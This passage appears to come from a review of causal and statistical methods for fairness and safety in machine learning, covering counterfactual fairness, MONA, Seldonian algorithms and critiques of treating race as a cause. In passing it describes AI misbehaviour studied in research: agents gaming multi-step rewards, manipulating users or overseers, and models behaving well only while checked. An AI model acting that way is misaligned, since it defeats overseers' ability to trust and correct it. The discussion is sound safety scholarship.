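Fairness researchers have adapted counterfactual fairness to language models mainly by comparing pairs of prompts. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls a model fair if its output stays the same when only a sensitive attribute in the input changes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses such pairs in training and requires the model to behave similarly on both prompts, but not to give identically worded answers. It uses a reward model's scores as a proxy for behaviour. The paper explains why standard reward models and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, do not enforce this requirement, and proposes training objectives that do.

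These methods are practical because they don't require anyone to draw a causal graph, but they test only the direct effect of the attribute. The university's grade predictor from the earlier example would pass because race is not one of its inputs, even though race affects its predictions through schooling.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) tries to include these indirect effects. A language model rewrites a person's record, changing the sensitive attribute and any other feature it could plausibly affect. The researchers then check the result against a causal graph that an algorithm inferred from the data. They describe this check as a practical proxy rather than evidence of exact causal effects, because no expert supplied the graph.

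On the safety side, *MONA* (2025) uses the test for instrumental control incentives to analyse a training method, also called MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so the agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. MONA scores each action only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to set up later rewards, which should make it harder for the agent to cheat over several steps. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

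This kind of analysis applies to what training rewards, which may differ from the incentive stated in a prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models in six settings. In four of them, the researchers stated an incentive in the prompt without changing any reward or decision rule, and the models' behaviour did not shift. A diagram that uses the stated incentive as the agent's utility could therefore predict manipulation that never happens. The same doubt applies to *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, which guides an agent by putting causal diagrams in its prompt, because this does not change what the model learned in training.

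Direct tests of behaviour can measure how strongly an agent responds to an incentive, which a causal diagram cannot show. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) places agents in a simulated workplace with an official procedure and a shortcut. Both versions of the task permit the shortcut, but it helps the agent in only one. If the agent takes the shortcut more often in that version, it probably does so because the shortcut is useful.

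Agents that work in teams raise a further problem, since a group may pursue a goal that none of its members has. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, 2026) count a group as a single agent if its behavior can be predicted by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. They used this definition to measure how far different voting systems turn voters into one collective agent. The work provides a foundation for studying teams of AI agents, but not yet a tool for controlling them.

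### Is race something one can change?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that causal diagrams misrepresent what categories such as race and gender are. The diagrams rely on *modularity*, the assumption that one can change a single causal link and leave everything else as it was.

Their analogy is a diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in the resurrection of Christ. Modularity implies that all Catholics could go to synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what "Catholic" means. But Mass is part of what Catholicism is, as hydrogen is part of water, and not a separate effect of it.

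Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same point about separating gender's direct and indirect effects on admission to Berkeley. They argue that the association between men and mathematics is part of what gender means in our society. If women applied to the same departments as men, gender would mean something different, so we may not be able to tell from the direct effect whether Berkeley discriminated in the society we have.

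They add that an official who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational, but does not discriminate in the way a sexist official does. Rejecting women is a distinctive wrong because being a woman brings disadvantages in many other parts of life. The indirect effects that an analyst sets aside are therefore part of what makes the direct effect so serious.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of Nora, a Latina woman who is refused a loan. Whether she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina depends on what else about her we keep the same, such as her neighbourhood or her family history. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that changing race alone seems to require the outdated view that race is a biological trait. They accept some uses of counterfactuals, but ask designers to state what they think race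 is and which comparisons they have chosen.

One reply is that researchers can change how others *perceive* a person's race. Kusner and colleagues suggested this when they proposed counterfactual fairness, but Kasirzadeh and Smart object that there is no agreed account of what people perceive. Rahmattalabi (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, refines the reply by requiring the analyst to specify when and how the perception changes. For example, a well-known experiment in which researchers changed the names on résumés measured discrimination based on names, and changing postcodes might have given a different result.

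The reply works well for a single decision by someone who can see or guess an applicant's race. It works less well for the hospital algorithm, which did not use race, so changing a patient's perceived race at the moment of scoring would not have changed the score. An analyst would have to look at years of earlier treatment to find the unfairness, and Rahmattalabi accepts that causal effects are harder to estimate over longer periods.

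Rahmattalabi also reports that causal versions of the common fairness criteria can hold together, unlike the statistical versions. The impossibility results described earlier still hold, because they concern criteria that compare two real groups, whereas the causal criteria compare each person with a hypothetical version of themselves in another group. A lender could meet all the causal criteria and still refuse creditworthy applicants more often in one group than in the other.

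The objection weakens the causal account of fairness more than the causal account of safety. Engineers can press a robot's stop button without changing anything else, so they don't need a theory of what a stop button is.

### Who decides which effects are wrong?

A causal graph cannot show whether an effect is wrong, so path-specific fairness leaves institutions to decide which causal paths are acceptable, as *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) points out. An institution accused of discrimination could therefore clear itself by declaring the disputed path legitimate. For example, a bank that charges more in black neighbourhoods could claim that address affects price for ordinary business reasons.

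Designers make a similar choice when they decide which parts of the world are delicate. In the recommender experiment described earlier, the researchers protected users' preferences but let the system influence loyalty. That seems reasonable for a news site. On a gambling site, loyalty may be addiction, and the company would have a financial reason not to protect users from it. The diagram might be the same in both cases. A regulator could at least require companies to publish these choices so that the people affected can challenge them.

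### Setting limits without a causal graph

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, treat unfair and unsafe behaviour alike without using a causal graph. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which should not exceed zero, and a maximum acceptable probability of failure, δ. The learning algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

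where D is the training data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model it produces. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

Their algorithms use one part of the data to choose a promising model and the rest to test whether it meets the limit with enough confidence. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "no solution found". This can happen when there is too little data, or when the user asks for fairness criteria that cannot all be met at once.

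One experiment used the entrance exam scores of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict their university grades. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. UMass' *AI Safety*, a guide by the same research team, puts the difference between these errors at about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The Seldonian algorithms kept this difference within 0.05 points, with about 95% probability. Thomas and colleagues also predicted whether students' grades would be above 3.0, using five definitions of fairness. Their algorithms reliably enforced all five without a significant loss of accuracy, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one.

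The other experiment concerned insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A standard learning algorithm often proposed changes that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a change, and it found improvements using between one and five months of data.

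The user of such an algorithm must recognise bad behaviour but doesn't need to know its cause. A doctor can mark a blood sugar reading as dangerously low without knowing which setting produced it. The method also avoids the dispute about whether gender is a cause, because the limit on grade predictions is based on average errors for real men and women. Unlike incentive analysis, it tests the model that training produced, whether or not that model is optimal.

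If δ is 0.05, the guarantee still allows up to 5% of possible training datasets to yield a model that breaks the limit. This does not mean that at most 5% of patients would be harmed. The guarantee also assumes that future data will resemble the training data. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes an extension for cases where the sizes of the groups change and the developer knows the new proportions or their range. That extension would not cover the recession in the earlier lending example, which changed how many people *within* a group would repay.

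*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has already trained. This further limit matters to the many companies that rent language models. Thomas and colleagues also say that their framework does not give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered. A user who counted only clicks would not notice a recommender manipulating people, but a causal diagram might reveal the incentive to manipulate before training. The Seldonian test might also miss a model that behaved well only while someone was checking.

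A developer could combine the two approaches by using an upper bound on counterfactual harm as the measure g. But if the developer allowed at most 5 harmed patients per 100 and had only survival data, both treatments in the earlier example would fail, because either might have harmed up to 20 per 100. Treatment 1 could pass only if the developer also knew that it never kills anyone.
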